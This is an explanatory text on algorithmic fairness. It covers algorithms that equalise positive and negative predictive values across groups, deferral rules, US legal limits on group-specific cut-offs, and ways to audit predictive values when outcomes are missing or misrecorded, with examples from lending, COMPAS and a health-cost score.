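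Zeng and colleagues give a simple check for whether the best rule with equal PPVs uses an ordinary cut-off in each group, selecting the most promising people. Their decision-maker weights false positives by c and false negatives by 1 − c, so the best cut-off without a fairness requirement is c. If applying that cut-off to everyone gives every group a PPV at least as high as the highest base rate of any group, then every best rule with equal PPVs uses ordinary group-specific cut-offs.

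If both mistakes are equally bad, the lender in the four-band example passes because its lowest PPV, 70%, is above the highest base rate, 56%. Baumann and colleagues' first population and first two COMPAS settings also pass. Their second and third populations fail, with a lowest PPV of 51% and a highest base rate of 60%. The COMPAS setting that led to near-total detention also fails. Failing does not guarantee that the best rule has an upper cut-off, since the best rule for the second population still selects from the top.

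The condition always holds if no group's base rate exceeds c. Zeng and colleagues therefore expect it to hold in lending, where defaults are expensive and c is high, and in hiring or admissions with few places, where base rates are low.

They also prove a partial converse for two groups. If the check fails because one group's PPV is below the other's base rate, and the first group makes up more than 2 / (2 + δ₁δ₂) of the population, then no best rule uses ordinary cut-offs in both groups. Here δ₂ is the fraction of the first group whose probability is more than δ₁ above c but still below the cut-off the group would need for its PPV to match the other's base rate. This bound is very conservative. In Baumann and colleagues' third population, it would apply only if the smaller group were less than about 0.4% of the total, but an upper cut-off was already best when that group was 9%.

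### The FairBayes-DPP algorithm

Zeng and colleagues turned their result into an algorithm called FairBayes-DPP, which adjusts the cut-offs of a model without retraining it:

1. Train an ordinary model to estimate each person's probability of having the outcome, using their group as one of the inputs.
2. Check the condition on the data. If it fails, stop and consider a different fairness measure.
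3. Pick a trial cut-off for one group, then search for the cut-off in every other group that gives the same PPV.
4. Calculate the total cost of the mistakes, repeat for many trial cut-offs, and keep the cheapest set.

They tested it first on simulated data in which one group had a base rate of 20% and the other's ranged from 20% to 60%. At 60%, the ordinary model had a PPV gap of 11.3 points, and the algorithm reduced it to 3.8 points while accuracy fell only from 78.1% to 77.8%. Some of the remaining gap is sampling noise, since both methods had a gap of almost 5 points on the test data even when both base rates were 20% and the best rule had no gap.

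The algorithm also narrowed the gap, with almost no loss of accuracy, on an income data set with groups defined by gender and on COMPAS data with groups defined by race. Both reductions were statistically significant over 100 runs. Because the runs reused the same two data sets, they are better evidence that the method is consistent than that it would work on other data.

The largest test used more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The model predicted attributes such as hair colour, and the algorithm was meant to equalise PPV between men and women. Zeng and colleagues kept 27 attributes that were neither very rare nor nearly universal in either sex. One of these, 'young', failed the condition. Among the other 26, the PPV gap shrank for 21 and grew for 5.

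| Attribute | PPV gap, ordinary model | PPV gap, FairBayes-DPP | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, FairBayes-DPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing earrings | 20.7 points | 7.5 points | 90.8% | 88.9% |
| Attractive | 16.9 | 7.5 | 82.6% | 82.5% |
| Blond hair | 11.9 | 2.8 | 95.9% | 95.8% |
| Narrow eyes | 6.3 | 11.0 | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| Receding hairline | 3.6 | 6.7 | 93.8% | 93.9% |
| Straight hair | 2.0 | 5.6 | 84.2% | 84.2% |

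The algorithm mostly failed on attributes that had a small gap to begin with. It chose its cut-offs on one set of photographs, and cut-offs that equalise PPV there may not do so on new ones, so the adjustment can add more error than it removes. Zeng and colleagues also found that the results were unstable when one group was very small, because the model then estimated that group's probabilities badly. A separate cut-off may therefore be hardest to set for the groups that most need one.

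### Legal limits on group-specific cut-offs

A group-specific cut-off treats two people with the same score differently because of their group, and American law restricts this. Congress banned it outright for employment tests in 1991. *Title VII Civil Rights Act 1964*, the text of the main federal law on job discrimination published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. There is no exception for an employer who wants to equalise PPV, and the ban applies whichever group the lower cut-off would favour.

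The ban ended race norming, in which public employment offices ranked job-seekers on an aptitude test against other members of their own racial group. Race norming evens out selection rates rather than PPVs, but it amounts to using a different cut-off for each group. A committee of the National Academies had recommended keeping some form of score adjustment, partly on grounds of social policy.

In *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down the race-conscious admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Court held that race may never count against an applicant, and reasoned that because places are limited, an advantage for some applicants is necessarily a disadvantage for others. Universities may still consider what an applicant writes about how race affected their life, if it relates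 to their character or abilities. A university that set a separate cut-off for each race would almost certainly lose under this reasoning, although the case was not about predictive values.

The ruling's reach beyond universities is less clear. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) points out that the Court decided the case under the Equal Protection Clause, which does not bind private companies directly, and that the doctrine targets racial classifications in individual decisions. On this view, a company may compare several models and choose the one with the smallest disparities, since every applicant then faces the same rule. Group-specific cut-offs are much closer to what the Court rejected.

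A designer might try to avoid the problem by basing cut-offs on something correlated with race, such as an applicant's postcode or high school. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, finds no clear legal test for when this is allowed. Such cut-offs would also equalise PPV less precisely, because the correlation is imperfect.

In 2026 the federal government moved further against race-conscious decisions and against disparate-impact liability, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even unintended ones. In June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. The office argued that the guidelines push employers towards race-based decisions, and that liability should require a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination (Knappenberger, 2026,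 *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). Civil rights advocates fear that this will make discrimination harder to prove (Hill, 2026, *DOJ Deems EEOC Protection Against Worker Discrimination Is Unconstitutional*).

In July the Education Department dropped its disparate-impact rule, as ABC News reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The EEOC has withdrawn its decades-old guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans, according to Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*. It has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its disparate-impact guidelines, which Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes as close to completion.

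These changes weaken the pressure on employers to even out selection rates, but they do not relax the rules on group-specific cut-offs. The 1991 ban on them is part of the statute, so an agency cannot withdraw it.

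## Equalising both predictive values

Separate cut-offs can equalise PPV between groups, but they usually leave NPV unequal, as they did for the lender in the four-band example. Benger and Ligett found the best rule that equalises both values, for any score that is calibrated within groups and takes a finite number of values. The method needs only each person's score and group, so it doesn't require retraining the model that produced the score.

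### What a score can achieve in one group

A combination of PPV and NPV is attainable in a group if some rule based on the score produces it in that group. Suppose 56 of the 100 applicants in group A would repay and the lender accepts 52 of the 100, so the base rate b is 0.56 and the selection rate s is 0.52. As before, b = s × PPV + (1 − s) × q, where q is one minus NPV. With b and s fixed, a higher PPV means a lower q, so PPV and NPV rise and fall together. On a graph of q against PPV, all of group A's pairs with the same selection rate lie on one straight line.

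A lottery that ignores the score is at one end of the line. The people it accepts and refuses both repay at the base rate, so PPV is 56% and NPV is 44%. The best rule is at the other end. PPV is the average score of the people accepted, so the lender gets the highest PPV by accepting the highest scores first. It accepts all 40 applicants at 0.9 and 12 of the 20 at 0.6, chosen at random. PPV is then 83.1% and NPV is 73.3%, and no other rule that accepts 52 people has a higher PPV or NPV.

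The lender can also achieve every pair between the two ends. It could toss a fair coin for each applicant, following the best rule on heads and the lottery on tails. PPV would then be 69.5% and NPV 58.7%, halfway along the line. Changing the coin's odds would give the other points between the two ends.

Repeating this for every selection rate gives the whole set of attainable pairs, and the best rules form its border. Write t for the score of the band in which the lender draws lots. For each band above it, multiply the band's share of the group by the amount its score exceeds t, and call the sum c. On the border:

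PPV = t + c / s

q = ((b − c) × PPV − t × b) / (PPV − t − c)

When lots are drawn at 0.6 in group A, c is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. A selection rate of 0.52 then gives a PPV of 0.6 + 0.12 / 0.52, which is 83.1%, as before. For each PPV below the top score, the second formula gives the lowest q and so the highest NPV. The corners of the border are the cut-offs that need no lottery. PPV cannot exceed the group's highest score, and q cannot fall below its lowest score.

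### Finding the best shared pair

Equal predictive values mean that every group has the same pair. For any PPV that two groups share, the highest NPV they can share is the lower of the two groups' best. For groups A and B:

| Shared PPV | Highest NPV in A | Highest NPV in B | Highest shared NPV | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 68.1% |
| 70% | 86% | 81.4% | 81.4% | 75.6% |
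| 80% | 80% | 74.1% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| 83.1% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 76.5% |
| 85% | 70.8% | 73.0% | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| 90% | 66.7% | 72.2% | 66.7% | 71.5% |

At a low PPV, group B limits the shared NPV. Above 83.1%, group A does.

Benger and Ligett prove that the best rule always lies on the border of the shared set, whatever the two kinds of mistake cost. Let a false positive cost m and a false negative cost n, and let b and s now refer to the whole population. The average cost per person is:

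b × n + s × (m − PPV × (m + n))

For a given selection rate, the cost falls as PPV rises, so the decision-maker should never stop short of the border. The search then runs along a single curve:

1. Start at the highest base rate of any group, since a shared PPV has to exceed it, and work up to the highest PPV that both groups can reach.
2. Split this range at every PPV that an ordinary cut-off produces in either group. Within each piece, the lottery stays in one band per group, so one formula for q covers each group.
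3. Find where the two groups' values of q are equal. This is a quadratic equation, so it happens at most twice in a piece. Split the piece there. On each part, the group with the higher q sets the border.
4. Calculate the cost at the ends of each part and at any point inside it where the cost stops falling and starts to rise, which means solving another quadratic.
5. Keep the cheapest point and work out each group's rule from it.

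For the lender, the pieces cover PPVs of 56% to 67.5%, 67.5% to 70%, 70% to 80%, and 80% to 90%. In the last piece, both groups have their lottery at 0.6, and the two values of q are equal when 0.13 × PPV² − 0.186 × PPV + 0.0648 = 0. The solutions are 60% and 83.1%, but only 83.1% lies in this piece. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, this point also has the lowest cost of any on the border.

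### The lender's options

The lender reaches this pair by accepting everyone at 0.9 in both groups and, at 0.6, 12 of the 20 applicants in group A and 3 of the 20 in group B.

| Rule | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | PPV in A and B | NPV in A and B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off of 0.6 | 60 | 30 | 80% and 70% | 80% and 81.4% | 79% |
| Best shared pair | 52 | 13 | 83.1% | 73.3% | 76.5% |
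| B's original pair | 73 | 30 | 70% | 81.4% | 75.6% |

Equalising both predictive values lowers the lender's accuracy by 2.5 points and harms group B most. Loans to group B fall from 30 to 13, and the share of its creditworthy applicants who get one falls from 62% to 32%, compared with a fall from 86% to 77% in group A. The shared NPV is also lower than either group's was before, so a refusal becomes weaker evidence of bad risk in both groups.

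If a repaid loan earns 1 unit and a default costs 1, the lender's profit falls from 48 units to 43. Equalising PPV alone cost the lender only 3 units.

The lender could instead leave group B's rule alone and change group A's to give the same values, a PPV of 70% and an NPV of 81.4%. With groups of equal size, this is slightly less accurate. If group B had ten times as many applicants, it would be the best way to equalise both values, earning 149 units compared with 120 for the first pair and 156 for the single cut-off. The lender would then be adjusting the smaller group's rule to match the larger group's predictive values.

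All these rules treat people with the same score differently because of their group, so the legal limits on group-specific cut-offs apply to them too.

### Passing over better applicants

To match group B's original PPV and NPV, the lender has to accept 73 of group A's applicants. Accepting the best 73 would give a PPV of 71.2% and an NPV of 84.7%, both higher than group B's, so the lender has to deliberately make some of its decisions in group A worse.

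It can do this in several ways:

- Mix the best rule with a lottery, as Benger and Ligett suggest. The lender then rejects about 2% of A's applicants at 0.9 and accepts about 6% of those at 0.1.
- Choose a cut-off that gives a PPV of 70%, then turn away a random 3% of the people who pass. Baumann and colleagues give a rule of this kind as an example.
- Accept everyone at 0.6 or above, but give 4 or 5 of the remaining places to applicants at 0.1 instead of 0.3.

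The lender need not reject anyone who scores 0.9, but under each of these rules it rejects someone while accepting a lower-scoring applicant from the same group. This is unavoidable, because a rule that never does so is a cut-off with at most a lottery in one score band, and such a rule gives 71.2%.

Baumann and colleagues state in their Theorem 4 that if a rule with equal PPV and equal NPV exists, the best such rule violates within-group fairness in all but one of the groups. This is because only cut-off rules reach the border of a group's attainable set. A shared pair of PPV and NPV on one group's border usually lies inside the other group's set, where a cut-off can't reach it. In each of their three simulated populations, the group with the higher base rate had to depart from its cut-off. They note that with different costs, the other group could have to do so instead.

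Canetti and colleagues prove that adjusting cut-offs cannot always equalise both predictive values, even when base rates are equal. In their example, half of each group has the outcome and scores run from 0.1 to 0.9. One group's scores are spread evenly and the other's bunch around 0.5. At any cut-off in the upper half, the bunched group has the lower PPV and the lower NPV. Raising its cut-off improves its PPV but lowers its NPV further. In the lower half, lowering its cut-off has the opposite effect. Both values can be equalised only by making less use of the better information about the first group.

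Baumann and colleagues describe an exception to the theorem. If the two groups' borders cross, both groups can reach the crossing point with cut-offs. They treat this as a coincidence, since a decision-maker who only wants equal PPV would rarely land on that point. But a decision-maker who wants both equalities has a reason to choose it, because the border of the region both groups can reach has a corner there that points towards higher profit. Group B sets that border on one side of the crossing, and group A sets it on the other.

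The lender's best pair, 83.1% and 73.3%, is such a crossing, so no applicant is denied a loan while a lower-scoring member of the same group gets one. It stays the best pair as long as a default costs between about 0.9 and 2.3 times the gain on a repaid loan. Theorem 4 is therefore too strong as stated, though it holds whenever the best pair is not a crossing.

Requiring equal NPV as well prevents the worst within-group unfairness that equal PPV can cause. In the third simulated population, the lender refused the smaller group's best applicants because its target PPV lay between the two base rates. When both values are equal across groups, a PPV above q must also be above every base rate, so no rule can select the worst people in only one group.

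### When no shared pair exists

Two groups share an attainable pair of predictive values if some people in the group with the lower base rate score above the other group's base rate, and some people in the group with the higher base rate score below the other's. Groups A and B meet both conditions. B has applicants who score 0.9, well above A's base rate of 56%, and A has applicants who score 0.1, well below B's 34%.

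These conditions are weak because they allow very lopsided rules. A rule can attain a pair close to the two base rates by accepting nearly everyone in one group and nearly no one in the other, like the earlier rule that accepted 99% and 1%.

If the conditions fail, a rule can satisfy sufficiency only by giving everyone in at least one group the same answer. For example, the lender could refuse all of group B, 34% of whom would repay, and accept 39 of the 40 applicants at 0.9 in group A. About 34% of those refused in group A would also have repaid. Knowing a refused applicant's group would then not help the lender predict repayment, but group B would have no PPV to compare.

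A third group makes it harder to equalise both values, because the shared PPV has to exceed the highest base rate and the shared NPV has to exceed one minus the lowest. Suppose three groups have base rates of 70%, 50% and 30%, and 20 of every 100 people in the middle group score 0.8, 60 score 0.5 and 20 score 0.2. The middle group can have a PPV above 70% only if its NPV is below 59%, but the group with a base rate of 30% needs an NPV above 70%. No pair of values therefore works for all three groups, although any two of them could share a pair if scores in the groups with base rates of 70% and 30% are spread widely enough.

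Baumann and colleagues add that even when the groups can share a pair of predictive values, adding groups leaves fewer pairs to choose from, so groups have to move further from their best rules and within-group unfairness increases. Benger and Ligett suggest that with many groups it may be better to minimise the differences in PPV and NPV than to require exact equality. This matters for auditors who treat each combination of race and sex as a separate group.

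### Three experiments

Benger and Ligett tested their algorithm on credit scores, COMPAS scores and income predictions. The credit data are the 2003 American scores described earlier, with "positive" meaning that the borrower did not default. The income task was to predict from census data whether Californians earned more than $50,000. In each case, the ordinary rule predicts positive when the estimated probability is above one half.

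| Data | Groups | PPV, ordinary rule | NPV, ordinary rule | Shared PPV | Shared NPV | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scores | White, Black | 91.0%, 78.5% | 80.2%, 87.1% | 91.2% | 76.5% | 88.2%, 86.8% |
| COMPAS | White, Black | 66.1%, 68.1% | 67.3%, 63.8% | 64.5% | 66.5% | 66.3%, 65.6% |
| Income | Men, women | 79.6%, 76.0% | 82.7%, 86.0% | 77.6–77.7% | 84.5% | 81.9%, 81.7% |

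Accuracy fell by at most 1.4 points, but a small change overall can be a large one for a minority. In the credit data, PPV for Black borrowers rose from 78.5% to 91.2% under a plain cut-off, which means that their cut-off went up. Their NPV fell by more than 10 points, so the share of refused Black applicants who would have repaid rose by the same amount. White borrowers' PPV hardly changed.

The COMPAS result is the opposite for the same group. The best shared rule labels Black defendants likely to reoffend at scores of 5 and above. This cut-off is lower than under the ordinary rule, so more of them get the label. If the label leads to detention, Black defendants are again worse off. In both data sets, the Black group's rule is a cut-off, and no cut-off gives the white group the shared pair of predictive values, as expected from Theorem 4.

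The three tests are not equally strong evidence. For COMPAS, Benger and Ligett assigned each score the combined reoffending rate of both races and treated the result as calibrated within each race. The equality in the table therefore holds in their model, but real outcomes would show some gap because white defendants with low scores reoffended less often than Black defendants with low scores. For the credit scores, they used the published statistics directly and did not check the rule on new borrowers.

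The income test is more realistic. Benger and Ligett trained a model, sorted its predictions for men and for women into 100 bins each, and used the share of high earners in each bin as the score. They then applied the algorithm to people the model had not seen and repeated this with 100 random splits of the data. The average PPV gap fell from 3.6 points to 0.5, and the average NPV gap from 3.3 points to 0.4.

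Scores are never perfectly calibrated, but if no score is off by more than 2 points in any group, the gap between groups in each predictive value cannot exceed 4 points. When Benger and Ligett used only a tenth of the income data to calibrate the scores, the gaps typically stayed below 1 point.

### The rule closest to separation

When base rates differ, an imperfect classifier with equal predictive values cannot also have equal error rates, but some such classifiers come closer than others. Benger and Ligett measure the distance by comparing each group's true and false positive rates with those of the whole population. They average the differences, counting each person once. With b and q again standing for the whole population, the distance for two groups is:

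k × (b × (1 − PPV) + q × (PPV − b)) / (PPV − q)

k depends only on the groups' sizes and base rates. For a given selection rate, the distance shrinks as PPV rises, so the closest rule also lies on the border, and the same algorithm finds it.

For the lender, the best shared pair of predictive values is also the closest to separation, at an average distance of 14 points. The single cut-off, which was set without either requirement, was under 9 points away. Even the best rule with equal predictive values can leave error rates much less equal than they were under a single cut-off.

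| Data | Rule | PPV | NPV | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scores | Most accurate | 91.2% | 76.5% | 86.8% |
| Credit scores | Closest to separation | 92.8% | 73.9% | 86.6% |
| COMPAS | Most accurate | 64.5% | 66.5% | 65.6% |
| COMPAS | Closest to separation | 68.1% | 63.8% | 65.3% |

Getting as close as possible to separation reduced accuracy by less than half a point in both data sets, but left a distance of 7 points for the credit scores and 15 for COMPAS. The COMPAS values are the ones Black defendants already had under the ordinary rule, so their cut-off stays the same, and the new rule labels fewer white defendants likely to reoffend. A court would probably struggle to defend that as a step towards fairer error rates.

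A decision-maker could also relax both requirements. *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* (Benger and Ligett, 2025) proves that when a person's group can be determined from the data, the best trade-offs between approximate sufficiency and approximate separation form a convex curve. The first small departure from exact sufficiency therefore gives the largest improvement in separation. When the group can't be fully determined from the data, exact sufficiency may be impossible, which Benger and Ligett take as an argument against leaving protected attributes out of a model.

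### Deferring some decisions

A classifier can also leave some cases undecided and pass them to someone else, such as a judge, a loan officer or a doctor who orders another test. Canetti and colleagues use this to equalise both predictive values using only two cut-offs for each group. The classifier predicts positive for people above the upper cut-off, predicts negative for people below the lower one, and defers on everyone in between.

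This works because moving the upper cut-off changes only PPV and moving the lower one changes only NPV. With a single cut-off, any change affects both. Canetti and colleagues prove that suitable cut-offs always exist if every group has the same set of at least two score values. Their method first finds the cut-offs that equalise each predictive value separately. If a group's two cut-offs overlap, the method moves them until they meet, which can only raise that group's PPV and NPV, and then makes the other groups' cut-offs stricter to match.

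In the four-band example, the lender only has to defer on 20 of the 200 applicants.

| Group | Accepted | Refused | Deferred | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 35 | 5, all at 0.3 | 80% | 81.4% |
| B | 15 | 70 | 15, all at 0.6 | 80% | 81.4% |

Nobody is treated worse than a lower-scoring member of their own group, and 81% of the decisions made are correct. But group B has three times as many people waiting for a decision as group A, and each of them has a 60% chance of repaying.

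The predictive values are equal only among the applicants the lender has already decided on. Suppose a loan officer then accepts the 15 deferred applicants from group B, who are good risks on balance, and refuses the 5 from group A, who are not. The final decisions are the same as under the single cut-off of 0.6, with PPVs of 80% and 70%.

Better judgement by the loan officer doesn't restore equality either. If the officer knew exactly which deferred applicants would repay, the final PPV would be 80.5% in group A and 87.5% in group B, because a larger share of B's loans would come from the officer's perfect decisions.

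### Equal error rates among decided cases

With enough deferrals, a classifier can have equal PPV, NPV and error rates across groups at once among the people it decides on, even when base rates differ. Canetti and colleagues defer on people at each score until the remaining people have the same mix of scores in every group. The remaining people then have the same base rate in every group, so any single cut-off gives each group the same percentages of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

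The smallest equal share of deferrals for groups A and B is 30%. The lender defers on 30 of the 40 applicants at 0.9 in group A, and on 10 applicants at 0.3 and 20 at 0.1 in group B. Each group then has 10 applicants left at 0.9 and 20 in each of the other bands. A cut-off of 0.6 gives both groups a PPV of 70%, an NPV of 80%, a true positive rate of 72% and a false positive rate of 22%.

The deferred applicants are the ones the lender was surest about. Most of group A's best applicants would have to wait for a second opinion they hardly need, so that A's remaining applicants resemble group B's. The conflict between the criteria still applies to the final decisions on everyone.

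Canetti and colleagues tried both kinds of deferral on COMPAS scores for 3,175 African-American and 2,103 Caucasian defendants in Broward County. With two cut-offs per group and no lottery, they made PPV and NPV approximately equal and deferred on fewer than 20% of defendants. They point out that the resulting rule was much stricter for African Americans.

To equalise the error rates too, they needed more deferrals:

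| Who is deferred | Share of all defendants deferred |
|---|---|
| African-American defendants only | About 36% |
| Caucasian defendants only | About 25% |
| The same share of each group | About 25% |

Deferring only on Caucasian defendants meant deferring on about two thirds of them. In all three versions, most deferrals were for defendants with very high or very low scores. With two cut-offs, the deferrals were for defendants with scores in the middle, where the score is least informative and a second look is most likely to help.

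### What happens to deferred people

Whether deferring a decision makes a process fairer depends mostly on what happens next. Canetti and colleagues note that a deferral can keep a defendant in jail until another hearing, or put a patient through an invasive test. A delayed loan may hurt poorer applicants more, even those who are almost certain to repay. The next decision-maker may also be biased. There is good reason to defer when the next step is a more accurate medical test, but less when it is a judge, who is also prone to errors.

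Error rates also become ambiguous when a classifier can defer. Suppose it predicts positive for half of the people in a group who do not have the outcome. If it predicts negative for the rest, its false positive rate is 50%. If it defers on them instead, the rate is 100% among decided cases but still 50% among everyone. Counting everyone treats a deferral as a correct answer, which is reasonable if a near-perfect test follows and too lenient if it doesn't. PPV and NPV avoid this ambiguity because they are calculated only from people who received a prediction, but this means they leave out everyone the classifier deferred on.

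Most systems instead defer when the model is unsure. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups, so abstaining on uncertain cases can widen accuracy gaps between groups and even lower accuracy for the groups that already had the worst predictions.

In the experiments in *Too Much of the Same* (2026), methods that learn when to hand cases to a person disproportionately handed over cases from the outcome class that was rarer in the training data. When the researchers removed examples of the other class to make it the rarer one, the methods disproportionately handed over cases from that class instead, with 10% of all cases handed over. The rarer class is an outcome, not a demographic group, but the person reviewing the cases would see a very unrepresentative sample. An auditor should therefore record whose cases were handed over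 and what happened to them afterwards, as well as the predictive values among the cases the classifier decided.

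## Measuring predictive values when outcomes are missing or misrecorded

Once an auditor has the four-cell table for each group, calculating PPV and NPV takes two divisions per group. Filling in the table is harder because the auditor needs the actual outcome of everyone who received a prediction. Some of those outcomes never happen, some records are wrong, and some decisions change the outcome that the classifier predicted. Chance also strongly affects the estimates for small groups.

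### Outcomes that nobody sees

A college learns how its admitted students did but not how rejected applicants would have done, so it can calculate PPV but not NPV. A court that detains everyone it predicts will reoffend can calculate NPV but not PPV. This is called the selective labels problem, a name that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues.

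Most risk tools only advise, so judges release some of the people a tool flags, and an auditor can count how many of them reoffend. The auditor must make an assumption about the flagged people who were detained. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) assumes that past decisions depended only on recorded information. The auditor can then estimate a detained person's risk from released people with the same record. But judges usually know more than the record contains. A judge who hears a defendant make threats in court will probably detain him, and an estimate based on released people with the same record will understate his risk.

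*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) replaces this assumption with a range. Suppose a tool flags 100 people in each of two groups, and in both groups 60% of the flagged people whom judges release reoffend.

| | Released | Released and reoffended | Detained | PPV with no assumption | PPV if detained people are 1 to 1.5 times as risky |
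|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 40 | 24 | 60 | 24–84% | 60–78% |
| Group 2 | 80 | 48 | 20 | 48–68% | 60–66% |

With no assumption, the lowest figure is the PPV if no detained person would have reoffended, and the highest is the PPV if all of them would have. Even under the narrower assumption, group 1's PPV could be from 6 points below group 2's to 18 points above it, although the released people look identical. The range is wider for group 1 because judges detained more of its members.

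The data can't determine the value 1.5, so someone has to choose it. Rambachan and colleagues therefore also calculate how large the hidden difference would have to be for a conclusion to fail. In their study of personal loan applications to a large Australian bank, a credit score seemed more accurate for higher-income applicants. They report the size of the hidden difference at which this gap would disappear, and a reader who knows the bank can judge whether it is realistic.

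A proxy for the missing outcome can narrow the range of possible predictive values. A lender may be able to find out whether a refused applicant defaulted on another bank's credit card, and a college could look up a rejected applicant's grades at another college. This works if the proxy matches the true outcome as often among refused applicants as among accepted ones with the same record.

### Lenient and strict judges

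Many courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of her 100 flagged defendants, and 54 of those released reoffend. The PPV for her defendants is between 54% and 64%, depending on how many of the 10 she detained would have reoffended. The same range applies to the defendants of a strict judge who released far fewer.

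In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone, so that the outcomes of the released defendants would reflect the true risk of the whole group. Because no such judge exists, they plot each judge's release rate against the outcomes of the people that judge released, fit a line, and extend it to a release rate of 100%. Their data cover 595,186 New York City cases and 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, and set it to recommend release for 73% of defendants, the city's actual rate.

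Arnold and colleagues estimate that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. They repeat the estimates with other lines in an online appendix. The two percentages above, combined with the algorithm's recommendation rates, give the predictive values below, assuming the two races had equal numbers of cases. PPV is the share of people recommended for detention who would commit misconduct if released.

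| Line through the judges | PPV, white | PPV, Black | NPV, white | NPV, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 60% | 61% | 74% | 70% |
| Quadratic | 48% | 73% | 73% | 76% |
| Local (their main choice) | 55% | 69% | 71% | 69% |

The PPV gap is about 1 point with a linear fit and 25 points with a quadratic fit, and the NPV gap changes direction between the two. PPV is especially sensitive to errors in the estimated base rate because the algorithm recommends detention for few people. It recommends detention for only about 22% of white defendants, so a 1-point error in their estimated base rate shifts their PPV by almost 5 points. Arnold and colleagues describe the racial difference among people recommended for detention as large but noisy.

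They also checked how much the missing outcomes affected their main measure, the gap in recommended release rates between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The gap was 7.9 points, and it was 1.2 points lower when calculated using only released defendants. They conclude that there is little scope for selection bias in this setting. This is reassuring about error rates, but the gap in PPV needs a separate check because it changes by 24 points depending on the shape of the fitted line.

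The method requires near-random assignment of people to decision-makers, some very lenient decision-makers, and observable outcomes for the people selected. Where it works, it can also improve predictions. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024), a version that corrected for the unseen outcomes and removed the racial gap in risk scores had 12.1% less squared error than a conventional model.

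### Trial admissions

The most direct remedy is to accept some people whom the classifier would reject. If a college turns down 1,000 applicants from a group, it could admit 100 of them by lottery. If 30 of the 100 graduate, the group's estimated NPV is 70%, give or take 9 points, with no assumptions about hidden information. The college can admit fewer students who are unlikely to graduate by giving better odds to applicants near the cut-off and weighting the results to compensate, as long as every rejected applicant has some chance of admission.

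Under random admission, 70 students fail a course the college expected them to fail, and perhaps end up in debt. A lender using the same method would lose money. A court would have to release at random some people it believes are dangerous. Few judges would accept that, so researchers in criminal justice can usually only calculate bounds and compare judges.

### Records that are wrong

Suppose a tool flags 100 people in each of two groups, and 60 people in each group have a record of reoffending. In the first group, all 60 did reoffend. In the second, only 40 did, and police wrongly arrested the other 20. The PPV calculated from the records is 60% in both groups, but the true PPV is 60% in the first and 40% in the second.

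Among the people flagged, write d for the share of true cases that have a record and f for the share of non-cases that have one. Then:

recorded PPV = d × PPV + f × (1 − PPV)

PPV = (recorded PPV − f) / (d − f)

In the second group, d is 1 and f is 1/3, which gives 40%. Errors that are the same in every group do less harm. If police caught half of all reoffenders in both groups and never arrested an innocent person, every recorded PPV would be half the true one, and a test for equality would still work. The test fails when d or f differs between groups, for example because police patrol one group's neighbourhoods more heavily.

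Small differences between groups in recording errors can make equal PPVs look unequal. COMPAS's PPV, measured by arrests, was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. If police had arrested one in ten of the flagged Black defendants who committed no offence, and the records were otherwise right, the true PPV would be 59% for both groups.

The formula requires d and f, which nobody can work out from the arrest records alone. *COMBO and COMMA* (2025) describes software packages for regression with misclassified yes/no outcomes, but these also require assumptions about the errors or outside evidence. An auditor's best option is often to find a second measure of the same outcome whose errors arise in a different way.

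### The health score that predicted cost

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial score that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the hospital they studied, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctor for consideration. The score was meant to find people with complex health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict medical costs, without using race as an input. The main sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

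| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score came close to sufficiency as a prediction of cost but fell far short as a prediction of illness, since Black patients at the automatic cut-off had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Both results hold because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this difference to less access to care, less trust in doctors, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

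They then simulated a fairer selection by replacing white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

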